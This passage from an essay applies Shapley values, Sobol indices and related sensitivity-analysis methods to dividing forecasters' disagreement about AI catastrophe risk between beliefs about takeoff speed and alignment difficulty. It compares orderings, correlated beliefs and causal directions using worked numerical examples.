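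- *Null player*: a belief that never changes the result gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the quantity to divide is the sum of two others, each belief's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four. The forecasters' gap shows why, since it consists of 18 points from takeoff alone, 12 from alignment alone, and 36 that appear only when both beliefs have changed. The null player axiom and efficiency together require that all 18 points go to takeoff and all 12 to alignment. The 36 points depend on takeoff and alignment in the same way, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 18. Additivity then gives takeoff 18 + 18 = 36 and alignment 12 + 18 = 30. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of ways to explain the outputs of machine learning models, describes the same step for a group of any size. Any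 gap can be broken down into pieces like these, so the axioms always determine exactly one division.

For two beliefs, then, the Shapley value is the equal split of the interaction that some economists use for pay gaps.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for the problem at hand, the smaller problems inside it, and their sums and differences. Here the smaller problems are what would remain if the forecasters disagreed only about takeoff or only about alignment. This result addresses the objection that additivity compares the forecasters' gap with unrelated gaps. Game theorists have also proved uniqueness without additivity, by keeping efficiency and symmetry and requiring that a belief's share depend only on the changes it makes to the result.

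### Moving both beliefs together

Another way to avoid choosing an order is to change both beliefs at once. Suppose the optimist's probability of a fast takeoff rises steadily from 20% to the pessimist's 80%, while their probability of hard alignment rises steadily from 30% to the pessimist's 90%. A small increase in either probability raises the risk by that increase times the current value of the other. The probability of hard alignment averages 60% during the change, so takeoff contributes 60 points × 60% = 36 points. The probability of a fast takeoff averages 50%, so alignment contributes 60 points × 50% = 30 points.

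These are the Shapley values again, because the probability of catastrophe in a Bayesian network is a sum of products, each containing one entry from each variable's table. For any function of that form, moving all the tables along a straight line gives the same division as averaging over every order, however many tables there are.

But the line has to be straight in probabilities. If the optimist's log-odds change at a steady rate instead, the path has the same endpoints but curves between them, and takeoff gets 58% of the gap. Someone who prefers a path to an average over orders therefore still has to choose the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces path-based methods to a separate tradition in machine learning, which began with a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan.

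### Shorrocks and income inequality

Economists face a similar problem when they ask how much of a country's inequality comes from wages and how much from investments. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, solves it by treating the sources as players and the inequality as the total to divide among them. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend using the method much more widely, because nearly everything economists study involves interactions. They list uses that include studies of racial differences in wealth and of why people claim disability insurance.

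Before averaging over orders, an analyst has to decide what removing a source of income means. Suppose Anna earns £40,000 in wages and £40,000 from investments, and Ben earns £20,000 in wages and nothing from investments. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income, is 0.30. If the analyst removes a source by sharing it equally between them, the Shapley values are 0.20 for investments and 0.10 for wages. If the analyst deletes the source instead, the Shapley values are 0.317 for investments, which is more than the total, and −0.017 for wages. Wages then seem to reduce inequality slightly because they are less unequal than investments, even though Anna's wages are twice Ben's.

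### Budhathoki's method for causal networks

In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) apply Shapley's rule to causal networks. They start with two datasets, such as a retailer's records from two weeks, that share one causal diagram but may differ in some of its mechanisms. They replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and record how much each replacement changes a summary of the variable they care about, such as the average stock level. Each change depends on which mechanisms they have already replaced, so they average each mechanism's effect over all possible orders.

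As a test, Budhathoki and colleagues took about 30,000 records from the 1994 US census and asked why men had higher incomes than women. Their diagram has arrows from education to occupation and from both of these to income. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education did different jobs. Almost none came from differences in education, or from differences in income between men and women with the same education and occupation. They warn that the shares depend on having the right diagram, and that data alone may not be enough to find it.

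They compare populations and periods, not beliefs, so applying their method to two forecasters is an analogy. The optimist's tables take the place of the old mechanisms, and the pessimist's take the place of the new ones. If both forecasters accept the same diagram, the arithmetic is exactly the same.

The justification applies less well to people's beliefs. Budhathoki and colleagues replace mechanisms separately because each one can change without affecting the others, as when demand for masks jumps but the factories stay the same. Beliefs may not be separable in this way. When Nadia changed her mind about brain emulation, her views of takeoff and alignment changed together.

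The method is still useful for forecasters because it treats the table for catastrophe as one more mechanism. In the 92-point version of the dispute, the forecasters differ on takeoff, alignment and the rule that combines them. The optimist thinks both conditions are needed for catastrophe, while the pessimist thinks either is enough. The optimist can adopt the pessimist's three views in six orders.

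| Order of changes | Points from takeoff | Points from alignment | Points from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, alignment, rule | 18 | 48 | 26 |
| Takeoff, rule, alignment | 18 | 12 | 62 |
| Alignment, takeoff, rule | 54 | 12 | 26 |
| Alignment, rule, takeoff | 6 | 12 | 74 |
| Rule, takeoff, alignment | 42 | 12 | 38 |
| Rule, alignment, takeoff | 6 | 48 | 38 |
| Average | 24 | 24 | 44 |

On average the rule accounts for 48% of the gap, and takeoff and alignment for 26% each. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) calls this way of assigning credit "order-invariant". The averages in the last row don't depend on the order, but the contributions in the rows above do, and takeoff's ranges from 6 to 54 points. Two forecasters who saw only the averages wouldn't know that takeoff hardly matters once the optimist has accepted the pessimist's other views.

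Budhathoki and colleagues also identify a quantity that can be divided among the mechanisms without averaging over orders. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If we apply it to the whole network, not just to the probability of catastrophe, it is a sum with one term for each mechanism. For the original pair of forecasters, who agree on the rule, takeoff contributes 51% of the divergence and alignment 49%.

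However, those figures come from measuring the pessimist's probabilities against the optimist's. Measured the other way round, takeoff contributes only 45%. Budhathoki and colleagues prefer to measure new data against an old model, but two forecasters have no such order. The divergence also counts every disagreement in the network, including any that have no effect on the risk, such as one about the colour of the first superintelligent robot if the diagram included it.

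### What the uniqueness theorem takes as given

By the theorem, only one rule satisfies the axioms once the analyst has chosen the contributors, the quantity to divide and the baseline, but the theorem doesn't determine how to choose them.

The quantity matters less than one might expect for these two forecasters. On the logarithms of risk, odds and survival, takeoff's Shapley share is 56%, 55% and 53%, compared with 55% in percentage points. Changing takeoff first gave anything from 18% to 56% on the same scales. But this agreement is partly built into the rule. When only two beliefs differ, takeoff's share is

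½ + ½ × (effect of takeoff alone − effect of alignment alone) / gap.

In percentage points this is ½ + ½ × (18 − 12)/66, or about 55%. The share stays near a half on any scale where the two separate effects are similar, or where both are small compared with the gap. But on the artificial scale that scored the four risks as 0, 1, 9 and 10, takeoff's Shapley share is 90%.

The shares are the same whether the analyst starts from the pessimist or the optimist, because each order from one retraces the steps of an order from the other in reverse. Starting from a third person can change the shares. Suppose the analyst compares each forecaster with someone neutral who gives 50% each to fast takeoff and hard alignment, and so puts the risk at 25%. The pessimist's estimate is 47 points higher, and takeoff accounts for 21 of those points. The optimist's is 19 points lower, and takeoff accounts for 12.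 Takeoff now accounts for 33 of the 66 points between the two forecasters, or half.

The choice of contributors can even reverse the ranking. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a model has a redundant input, which always has the same value as another. The same situation would arise here if an analyst listed both "takeoff is fast" and "AI research speeds up sharply", and both forecasters treated these as the same claim. Changing either belief would also change the other, so whichever came second would add nothing. Takeoff and its duplicate would get 15 points each, or 30 in total, and alignment would get 36. Alignment would then look like the bigger disagreement, even though neither forecaster's beliefs had changed.

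The analyst could avoid this by treating the two as a single contributor, and Audoly and colleagues recommend a version of the rule that handles groups. But real beliefs often overlap without being identical, and then it isn't obvious which ones to group. Kumar and colleagues discuss another remedy, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They consider this remedy seriously limited because it is sensitive to what the analyst already knows about the causes.

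### Criticism from machine learning

Much of the recent argument about Shapley values comes from machine learning, where people use them to say how much each input contributed to a model's output. A bank that refused a loan based on a model's output might want to know how much the applicant's income and age each contributed to that output.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same share, even when one is much larger than the rest. Something similar happens if the optimist is certain that takeoff will be slow and that alignment is easy. Suppose the pessimist gives 80% to a fast takeoff and 10% to hard alignment. Their risk estimates differ by 8 points, and each belief gets 4. Each would still get 4 if the pessimist's two probabilities were swapped, even though the forecasters would then disagree much more about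 alignment than about takeoff.

They also complain that you can't tell from a Shapley value what would happen if you changed one input. Takeoff's share is 36 points, but adopting the pessimist's view of takeoff never raises the optimist's estimate by that amount. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging every possible contrast is a sensible way to explain something, since people usually want one particular contrast. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the values but still used them to decide whether a model was ready. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a similar criticism by Verdinelli and Wasserman, that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any tangible property.

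With two beliefs, the Shapley value has an interpretation that a funder could understand. The 36 points are the gap that would remain if the forecasters kept their views of takeoff but agreed on a 60% probability of hard alignment, halfway between their current views. This interpretation does not generally hold when three or more beliefs all interact, because the Shapley value may then differ from the gap that would remain if the forecasters agreed on the halfway points for the other beliefs.

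Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, object that very different situations can have the same Shapley values. For example, if takeoff always added 36 points and alignment always added 30 for another pair of forecasters, their shares would be the same as the pessimist and the optimist's, but there would be no interaction. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to additivity, and propose rules that drop it but keep the other properties they consider necessary. An analyst can avoid this problem more simply by reporting the 18 points from takeoff alone, the 12 from alignment alone and the 36 from their interaction alongside the shares.

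*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejected the whole approach, calling Shapley values for explaining models "fundamentally flawed" because they can give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, accept that the standard scores have this flaw but argue that it comes from the quantity being divided, not from Shapley's rule for dividing it. One of their examples is a model with two yes-or-no inputs. With one choice of numbers, the model outputs 1 whenever the first input is yes. When the first input is no, it outputs 1.5 if the second is yes and −0.5 if the second is no. When both inputs are yes, the first alone guarantees an output of 1, yet the standard method gives it a score of zero and all the credit to the second.

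This happens because the standard method fills in unknown inputs by averaging over their possible values. In this example, the first input is yes, but its explanation is affected by averages that include cases where it is no. Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but replace the average with a quantity based on logic. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) has since extended the examples of misleading scores to models with continuous outputs.

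The forecasters' calculation doesn't have this flaw, because every step uses either the optimist's view or the pessimist's and never averages over unknown beliefs. But it relies on combinations of views that may never occur in reality, a related weakness that Kumar and colleagues describe. One of the four risk estimates combines the optimist's view of takeoff with the pessimist's view of alignment. If nobody could sensibly hold both views, it is unclear why that estimate should affect the shares.

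### Fairness between people and between beliefs

Shapley's axioms make sense for the singer and the guitarist because the £400 has to go to someone, and either musician could complain about being paid less than an equal partner. But an analyst who gives takeoff too few points wrongs nobody, so applying the axioms to explanations needs some other justification.

The null player axiom makes sense here, since a belief that never affects the risk explains none of the gap. Additivity is more controversial. Kumar and colleagues say that the sum of two games isn't especially meaningful, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". But such sums are meaningful here, because the total risk in MTAIR is the risk of a takeover plus the risk of a loss of control without one. It would be odd if takeoff explained 10 points of a disagreement about the first risk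 and 5 points about the second, but not 15 points of the total.

Efficiency and symmetry are harder to defend. Unlike the duo's earnings, the 36 points don't have to be divided, so a follower of Lewontin can reject efficiency. Symmetry splits the points equally because nothing in the calculation favours either belief, but that isn't evidence that each is responsible for half.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) likewise observes that the axioms leave it unclear what the values mean as measures of importance, and points to other rules from the same branch of game theory. The Shapley value may still be a good convention for comparing many pairs of forecasters, since it treats every pair alike. But choosing it is like choosing to charge departments for a shared lobby by floor area rather than by number of staff, and a forecaster who would divide the 36 points differently needn't be wrong about AI.

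## Dividing the spread of opinion among many experts

A hundred experts form 4,950 pairs, so dividing the gap in every pair would produce thousands of answers. Analysts usually divide the variance of the whole group's estimates instead. The variance summarises all the pairs in one number because it is half the average squared gap between the estimates of two experts drawn at random with replacement.

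Most of the methods come from engineering. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss use them in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) to find which uncertain inputs matter most in models of a river flood and the COVID-19 pandemic. We can apply the same methods to a disagreement by treating each expert as one run of a model, with the expert's beliefs as the inputs and their risk estimate as the output.

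### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of four kinds of forecaster, one for each combination of the pessimist's and the optimist's views on takeoff and alignment. Their risk estimates are 6%, 18%, 24% and 72%, with a mean of 30%. Those who share the pessimist's view of takeoff have a mean of 48%, and those who share the optimist's view have a mean of 12%. So a forecaster's view of takeoff moves their estimate 18 points up or down from the overall mean, on average. Similarly, their view of alignment moves it 15 points up or down. These are the *main effects*, and the interaction is the variation in the estimates that they don't account for.

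| View of takeoff | View of alignment | Mean | Takeoff | Alignment | Interaction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's | Pessimist's | 30 | +18 | +15 | +9 | 72% |
| Pessimist's | Optimist's | 30 | +18 | −15 | −9 | 24% |
| Optimist's | Pessimist's | 30 | −18 | +15 | −9 | 18% |
| Optimist's | Optimist's | 30 | −18 | −15 | +9 | 6% |

The variance of the four estimates is 630. The variances of the three effects are 18² = 324, 15² = 225 and 9² = 81, which also add up to 630. Takeoff therefore accounts for 51% of the spread, alignment for 36% and their interaction for 13%.

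These percentages are *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The index for the main effect of belief *i* is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Y is an expert's risk estimate, and Xᵢ is the expert's view on question *i*. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the mean estimate among experts who share that view, so the formula compares the variance of these means with the variance of the individual estimates. The *total index* also includes every interaction that involves the view. For takeoff it is 51% + 13% = 64%, which is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, among experts who agreed about alignment.

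The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. Here the covariances are zero, because knowing a forecaster's view of takeoff doesn't help predict their view of alignment. Iooss and Prieur (2017) point out in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that when the inputs are independent, there is only one way to split the variance into main effects and interactions. Unlike when dividing a gap, the analyst doesn't have to choose whose beliefs to start from.

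The interaction made up 55% of the gap when the optimist changed one belief at a time, but it makes up only 13% of this group's variance. The main effect of takeoff is an average over both views of alignment, so it already includes part of what the earlier calculation counted as interaction. All three shares of the variance would change if the group contained more optimists.

### When beliefs go together

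Experts' beliefs about different questions in AI are correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements. Those who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. Field describes two clusters of belief: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

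To see what this does to the calculation, suppose that every expert multiplies their probability of a fast takeoff by their probability of hard alignment, as the pessimist and the optimist do. The logarithm of an expert's risk estimate is then X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is the logarithm of the first probability and X₂ is the logarithm of the second. The two beliefs don't interact on this scale, so dependence is the only complication. Suppose also that X₁ and X₂ each have a variance of 1 across the experts, and that their correlation is 0.8. The total variance is

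1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

Suppose we know only an expert's view of takeoff, X₁. If X₁ is one unit above average, our best guess is that X₂ is 0.8 units above average, so we expect their sum to be 1.8 units above average. (This assumes that the best guess follows a straight line, as it does for bell curves.) The variance of 1.8X₁ is 1.8² = 3.24, which is 90% of the total variance of 3.6. Learning X₂ as well adds only the part of X₂ that X₁ did not predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 10% of the total.

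If we start with alignment, the figures swap, so alignment explains 90% and takeoff adds 10%. An analyst could therefore use the same data to report that disagreement about AI risk is almost entirely about takeoff or almost entirely about alignment, depending on which they entered first.

The Sobol indices no longer make sense as shares. Each main effect is 90%, so the usual formula sets their interaction to −80% to make the three sum to 100%, although there is no interaction. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) warns about negative values like this one. The total index for each belief is only 10%, which is less than its main effect, even though the total is supposed to include the main effect.

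We could report the overlap as a separate share, as we did with the interaction, but there are at least two ways to measure it. One is the share of the variance among experts that either belief could predict, which is 80%, because each belief adds only 10% to what the other predicts. We could instead measure how much the correlation widens the experts' disagreement. The variance is 1 + 1 + 1.6, and it would be 44% smaller if the two beliefs were unrelated, so by this measure 44% is shared.

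When two beliefs are negatively correlated, we may learn little about an expert's estimate from either one alone. Suppose experts who expect a fast takeoff tend to think alignment is easy, so that the correlation is −0.8. The effects of the two beliefs on their estimates mostly cancel, and the total variance falls to 0.4. Whichever belief we enter first explains 10% of that variance, and the second adds the other 90%.

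### Shapley effects

Each belief explains 90% of the variance if it comes first and 10% if it comes second, so averaging the two orders gives each belief 50%. These averages are called *Shapley effects*. They are Shapley values in which the value of a set of beliefs is the variance that the set explains.

Owen and Prieur trace the recent work to a 2014 paper by Owen on independent inputs and a 2016 paper by Song, Nelson and Staum, who recommended the method for dependent inputs and named it. The idea appeared earlier in regression analysis. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the explanatory variables to a regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit.

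Shapley effects always add up to 100% and are never negative, so they look like ordinary shares even when the Sobol indices don't. They also work when some combinations of beliefs never occur. Some other methods fail in that case, including a version of the Sobol decomposition for dependent inputs. This matters for surveys of experts, because perhaps nobody expects a very fast takeoff and also thinks alignment is trivial.

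Averaging makes the shares of correlated beliefs more equal. Suppose experts differ twice as widely about alignment as about takeoff, so that X₂ has a variance of 4 and X₁ still has a variance of 1. If the beliefs are uncorrelated, takeoff gets 20%. If their correlation is 0.8, takeoff gets 43%, even though the experts disagree about it no more than before. If the correlation is perfect, each belief gets 50%, even if one varies much more than the other.

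### Credit for a belief that nobody uses

Suppose now that the experts base their risk estimates on X₁ alone and ignore X₂, but the correlation between the two is still 0.8. To fit this to AI, let X₁ be their view of alignment and X₂ their view of takeoff. If we enter alignment first, it explains everything and takeoff adds nothing. If we enter takeoff first, it explains 0.8² = 64%, because it is a good guide to what an expert thinks about alignment, and alignment adds the remaining 36%. The Shapley effects are therefore

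alignment: ½ × (100% + 36%) = 68%

takeoff: ½ × (64% + 0%) = 32%.

Views on takeoff get almost a third of the credit for the spread, although no expert in the group would change their estimate if they changed only their view of takeoff. In general, if the two beliefs have correlation ρ, the belief that doesn't affect the estimates gets ρ²/2 of the credit.

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this problem "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Takeoff adds information about the experts when it comes first, so the result is consistent with Shapley's axiom that a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. In the gap between the pessimist and the optimist, by contrast, a belief counted only if substituting it changed the calculation.

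Whether the 32% is a mistake depends on why someone wants the figure. A pollster who could ask only one question would benefit from knowing that views of takeoff predict most of the variation in risk estimates. But the figure would mislead someone choosing a debate topic, because arguments that changed only the experts' views of takeoff would not change their risk estimates. Owen and Prieur defend equal shares in the extreme case where each belief exactly determines the other. The risk estimate is then a function of either belief alone, so the data can't show which one the experts use.

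### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues propose a different rule, which gives nothing to a belief that the experts don't use. With two beliefs, it divides the whole variance in proportion to how much each belief adds when it comes last. In the previous example, alignment adds 36% and takeoff adds 0%, so alignment gets all the credit. In the earlier example, where experts use both beliefs equally, each adds 10% when it comes last, so they still get 50% each. With more beliefs, the rule averages over all orders, as Shapley's does, but gives some orders more weight than others. The resulting shares are called *proportional marginal effects*.

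These shares also don't move closer together as the correlation rises. When experts differ twice as widely about alignment as about takeoff, takeoff's share is 20% whether or not the beliefs are correlated.

The rule divides what two beliefs explain jointly in proportion to what each adds on its own, rather than equally, which favours the stronger belief. Unlike Shapley's rule, it gives different answers depending on whether the analyst counts up from no beliefs or down from all of them. Herin and colleagues count down, by asking what the analyst would lose by leaving a belief out. Counting up would give the unused belief about takeoff 39% instead of zero, because it explains 64% by itself and alignment explains 100%.

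Very closely related beliefs also create a practical difficulty. Suppose the logarithm of risk is X₁ + 3X₂, each belief has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Proportional marginal effects give X₁ 10% and X₂ 90%, while Shapley effects give them almost exactly half each. Proportional marginal effects correctly reflect that X₂ counts for more in the experts' calculations. But they depend on what each belief adds when it comes last, which is only about 0.1% of the variance for X₁ and 1.1% for X₂. In a real survey, a few careless answers could easily reverse the order of these amounts.

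Foucault and colleagues compared Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects on a model of the radiation that children's organs absorb during CT scans. The model has eight inputs, some of them correlated, including the patient's age and the scanner's settings. Proportional marginal effects separated the important inputs from the others more clearly, but Foucault and colleagues concluded that the methods are "intrinsically different, but complementary". Using both on a survey of experts could show whether views of takeoff predict risk estimates only because they are correlated with something else. This would be the case if takeoff had a large Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect near zero.

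### Telling interaction from dependence

Shapley effects also cannot distinguish interaction from dependence, a limitation that Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) list in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. For example, takeoff and alignment each have a Shapley effect of 50% in all three groups of experts.

| Group | How experts combine their beliefs | Correlation | Explained by the first belief entered | Added by the second |
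|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X₁ + X₂ | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| B | X₁ + X₂ | 0.8 | 90% | 10% |
| C | X₁ × X₂ | 0 | 0% | 100% |

X₁ and X₂ are distances above or below the average view. In group C, a higher probability of fast takeoff raises the estimates of experts who are more worried than average about alignment and lowers the estimates of the rest. The effect is purely an interaction, so neither belief alone predicts an expert's estimate.

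Suppose everyone adopted the average view of takeoff but kept their own view of alignment. The variance would fall by 50% in group A and by 72% in group B (from 3.6 to 1). In group C it would fall to zero, because every expert would be multiplying by zero. But if group C instead agreed on a view of takeoff one unit above the average, its variance would not fall at all. A funder who saw only the two 50% shares couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

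Publishing the last two columns of the table as well as the Shapley effects would help, but the effects of interaction and dependence can cancel out. In the group with four kinds of forecaster, takeoff and alignment explain 51% and 36% when entered first, which add up to less than 100% because of the interaction. If the two views had a correlation of 0.13, those figures would rise to 57% and 43% and add up to 100%, as if there were neither interaction nor dependence. An analyst therefore also needs the correlation between the beliefs and some idea of how the experts combine them.

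### What a survey of AI experts would need

There seems to be no published regression of experts' probabilities of catastrophe on their beliefs about takeoff speed. The closest study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), is about economics. It reports on a survey that the institute ran with co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and elsewhere. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

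The participants forecast how the US economy would develop, and made further forecasts that assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% without this assumption, and experts expected around 4% with it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* divides the variance of the experts' forecasts and finds that they disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how fast AI will progress.

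If the same were true of catastrophe, most of the disagreement would lie in the table for catastrophe, and less of it in the probability of a fast takeoff. The economic result can't establish that, because growth and catastrophe are different outcomes, and the speed of progress towards highly capable AI is not the same as the speed of takeoff afterwards. The study's design is still worth copying, because asking all the experts to assume the same scenario separates which scenario they expect from what they think would follow from it.

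A similar study of catastrophe would need the same people to estimate takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and the risk itself. Separate surveys on each question wouldn't show how the answers are correlated, just as the separate curves in the 2023 Analytica model don't. Field's survey records which answers each participant gave, but participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, so there are no probability estimates whose spread an analyst could divide.

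The participants would also have to answer identical questions. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which the median date for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about AI that could do most human professions or about the full automation of labour. If experts defined a fast takeoff differently, that would also add to the measured spread.

The shares depend on the correlation between beliefs, and a small survey gives only a rough estimate of it. In the example with X₁ + X₂ and equal variances, the belief entered first explains (1 + ρ)/2 of the total variance, where ρ is the correlation. If a survey of 20 experts found a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the first belief's share could be from 78% to 96%. With 100 experts, the range would narrow to between 86% and 93%. Surveys with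 more questions would need more people, especially to test for interactions. Experts' actual estimates also depend on beliefs that no survey asks about, so part of the variance would remain unexplained.

Finally, the analyst has to state the scale. For the four kinds of forecaster, takeoff's main effect accounts for 51% of the variance in percentage points and 61% on the logarithm of risk. The scale also determines which experts' estimates the analysis mostly explains. If four experts put the risk at 0.01%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the expert who said 50% supplies 73% of the variance in percentage points, but the expert who said 0.01% supplies 70% of it on the logarithmic scale.

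An answer of exactly zero has no logarithm, so the analyst would have to drop it or replace it with a small number. Replacing it with 0.0001% instead of 0.01% could change the results considerably. Field describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero and gives Yampolskiy's as 99%, so an analyst who surveyed both would face this choice.

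## Using causal order to divide credit between correlated beliefs

If a fast takeoff would itself make alignment hard, an analyst could consider takeoff first, because causes come before effects. The analyst would credit takeoff with everything that follows from it, including its effect on alignment, and credit alignment only with what is left. This would also settle how to divide the overlap between correlated beliefs. Shapley effects divide that overlap by averaging over every order, on the grounds that no order seems better than the others.

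### A pessimist and an optimist with connected beliefs

So far the pessimist and the optimist have treated takeoff and alignment as unrelated. Suppose they now think alignment is more likely to be hard if takeoff is fast, because developers will have less time to solve the problem. The pessimist gives hard alignment a probability of 95% if takeoff is fast and 70% if it is slow. The optimist's figures are 70% and 20%. The pessimist still gives a fast takeoff a probability of 80% and the optimist 20%, so their overall probabilities of hard alignment remain 90% and 30%. They still agree that a catastrophe happens if and only if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard.

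| Takeoff | Alignment | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hard | 80% × 95% = 76% | 20% × 70% = 14% |
| Fast | Easy | 80% × 5% = 4% | 20% × 30% = 6% |
| Slow | Hard | 20% × 70% = 14% | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| Slow | Easy | 20% × 30% = 6% | 80% × 80% = 64% |

The top row gives their risks of catastrophe, which are 62 points apart. The gap was 66 points when the beliefs were unconnected. It shrank because the connection adds 8 points to the optimist's risk and only 4 to the pessimist's.

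If the arrow runs from takeoff to alignment, the network has one table for takeoff and another for alignment given takeoff. When the optimist adopts the pessimist's 80% for a fast takeoff but keeps their own table for alignment, their risk rises from 14% to 56% (80% × 70%), an increase of 42 points. If the optimist has already adopted the pessimist's table for alignment, the same change raises their risk from 19% (20% × 95%) to 76%, an increase of 57 points. Takeoff's Shapley share is the average of these increases, 49.5 points, or about 80% of the 62-point gap.

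That is much more than the 55% it had when the beliefs were unconnected, because changing one's mind about takeoff now also changes the probability that alignment is hard. If the optimist adopts only the pessimist's view of takeoff, their overall probability of hard alignment rises from 30% to 60%, halfway to the pessimist's 90%.

### Reversing the arrow

The same beliefs fit a network whose arrow runs from alignment to takeoff. A modeller might draw it this way if they thought an AI nobody could control would improve itself without permission. The network has one table for alignment and another for takeoff given alignment, both calculated from the probabilities of the four combinations above. The pessimist's probability of hard alignment is 90% (76% + 14%), and their probability of a fast takeoff given hard alignment is 84.4% (76/90). The optimist's figures are 30% and 46.7% (14/30).

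In this network, adopting someone's view of takeoff means adopting their probability of a fast takeoff for each answer about alignment. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's view of takeoff first, the optimist's risk estimate rises from 14% to 25.3% (30% × 84.4%). If the optimist adopts it after adopting the pessimist's view of alignment, the estimate rises from 42% (90% × 46.7%) to 76%.

| Direction of the arrow | Takeoff changes first | Takeoff changes last | Average |
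|---|---|---|---|
| From takeoff to alignment | 42 points (68%) | 57 points (92%) | 49.5 points (80%) |
| From alignment to takeoff | 11.3 points (18%) | 34 points (55%) | 22.7 points (37%) |

Takeoff accounts for most of the disagreement in one network and just over a third in the other, although neither forecaster has changed the probability of any combination of events.

For the same reason, the forecasts can't show which arrow is right. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013) proves that a modeller can reverse a single arrow without changing which sets of beliefs the network can represent exactly when the two variables it connects have arrows from the same other variables. Nothing else points to takeoff or alignment here, so the arrow between them is reversible. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) explains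 that diagrams with hidden common causes or feedback loops also have equivalents of this kind.

Budhathoki and colleagues had the same difficulty with their census data. They used statistical tests to find which of education, occupation and income were connected, but relied on general knowledge for the directions, such as the fact that changing jobs mainly affects income and not the reverse. That assumption is easy to accept, but general knowledge is much less help in deciding whether takeoff affects alignment or alignment affects takeoff, because nobody has watched a takeoff.

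Asking how a forecaster would respond to other news can help show whether takeoff affects alignment in their model or alignment affects takeoff. Suppose they think a shortage of computer chips would slow takeoff and has no other bearing on alignment. If takeoff affects alignment in their model, news of a shortage should make them less worried about alignment. If alignment affects takeoff, the news shouldn't change their view of alignment. This test relies on them being right that a shortage has no other effect on alignment. Asking them to suppose that takeoff is slow would be less informative, because some forecasters treat such a supposition as news and others as an intervention.

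### A third belief that drives both

Possibly neither arrow is right. Suppose the forecasters' underlying disagreement is about whether general intelligence comes from a few simple principles. Both think that if it does, takeoff will probably be fast, because one discovery could greatly increase AI capabilities at once. They also think alignment will probably be hard in that case, because the resulting AI would be unlike anything developers had tested. If they knew whether intelligence comes from simple principles, they would treat takeoff speed and alignment difficulty as unrelated.

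| | If there are simple principles | If there aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fast takeoff | 85.5% | 7.8% |
| Probability of hard alignment | 95.5% | 17.8% |

The forecasters agree on everything in this table and differ only on how likely it is that there are simple principles, which the pessimist puts at 92.9% and the optimist at 15.7%. These figures reproduce, to the nearest percentage point, every probability the forecasters gave to the four combinations of takeoff and alignment. The pessimist's 76% risk, for example, is 92.9% × 85.5% × 95.5%, plus 0.1 percentage points from the case without simple principles.

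All 62 points now go to the belief about simple principles and none to takeoff, because the forecasters would agree about takeoff if they agreed about simple principles. They still give a fast takeoff probabilities of 80% and 20%, and might well name takeoff if asked what they disagree about.

So takeoff's share of the credit could be 80%, 37% or 0% with the same beliefs about takeoff, alignment and catastrophe, depending on why fast takeoff and hard alignment are correlated. More than one explanation could hold, since a fast takeoff could make alignment harder even if the two had a common cause.

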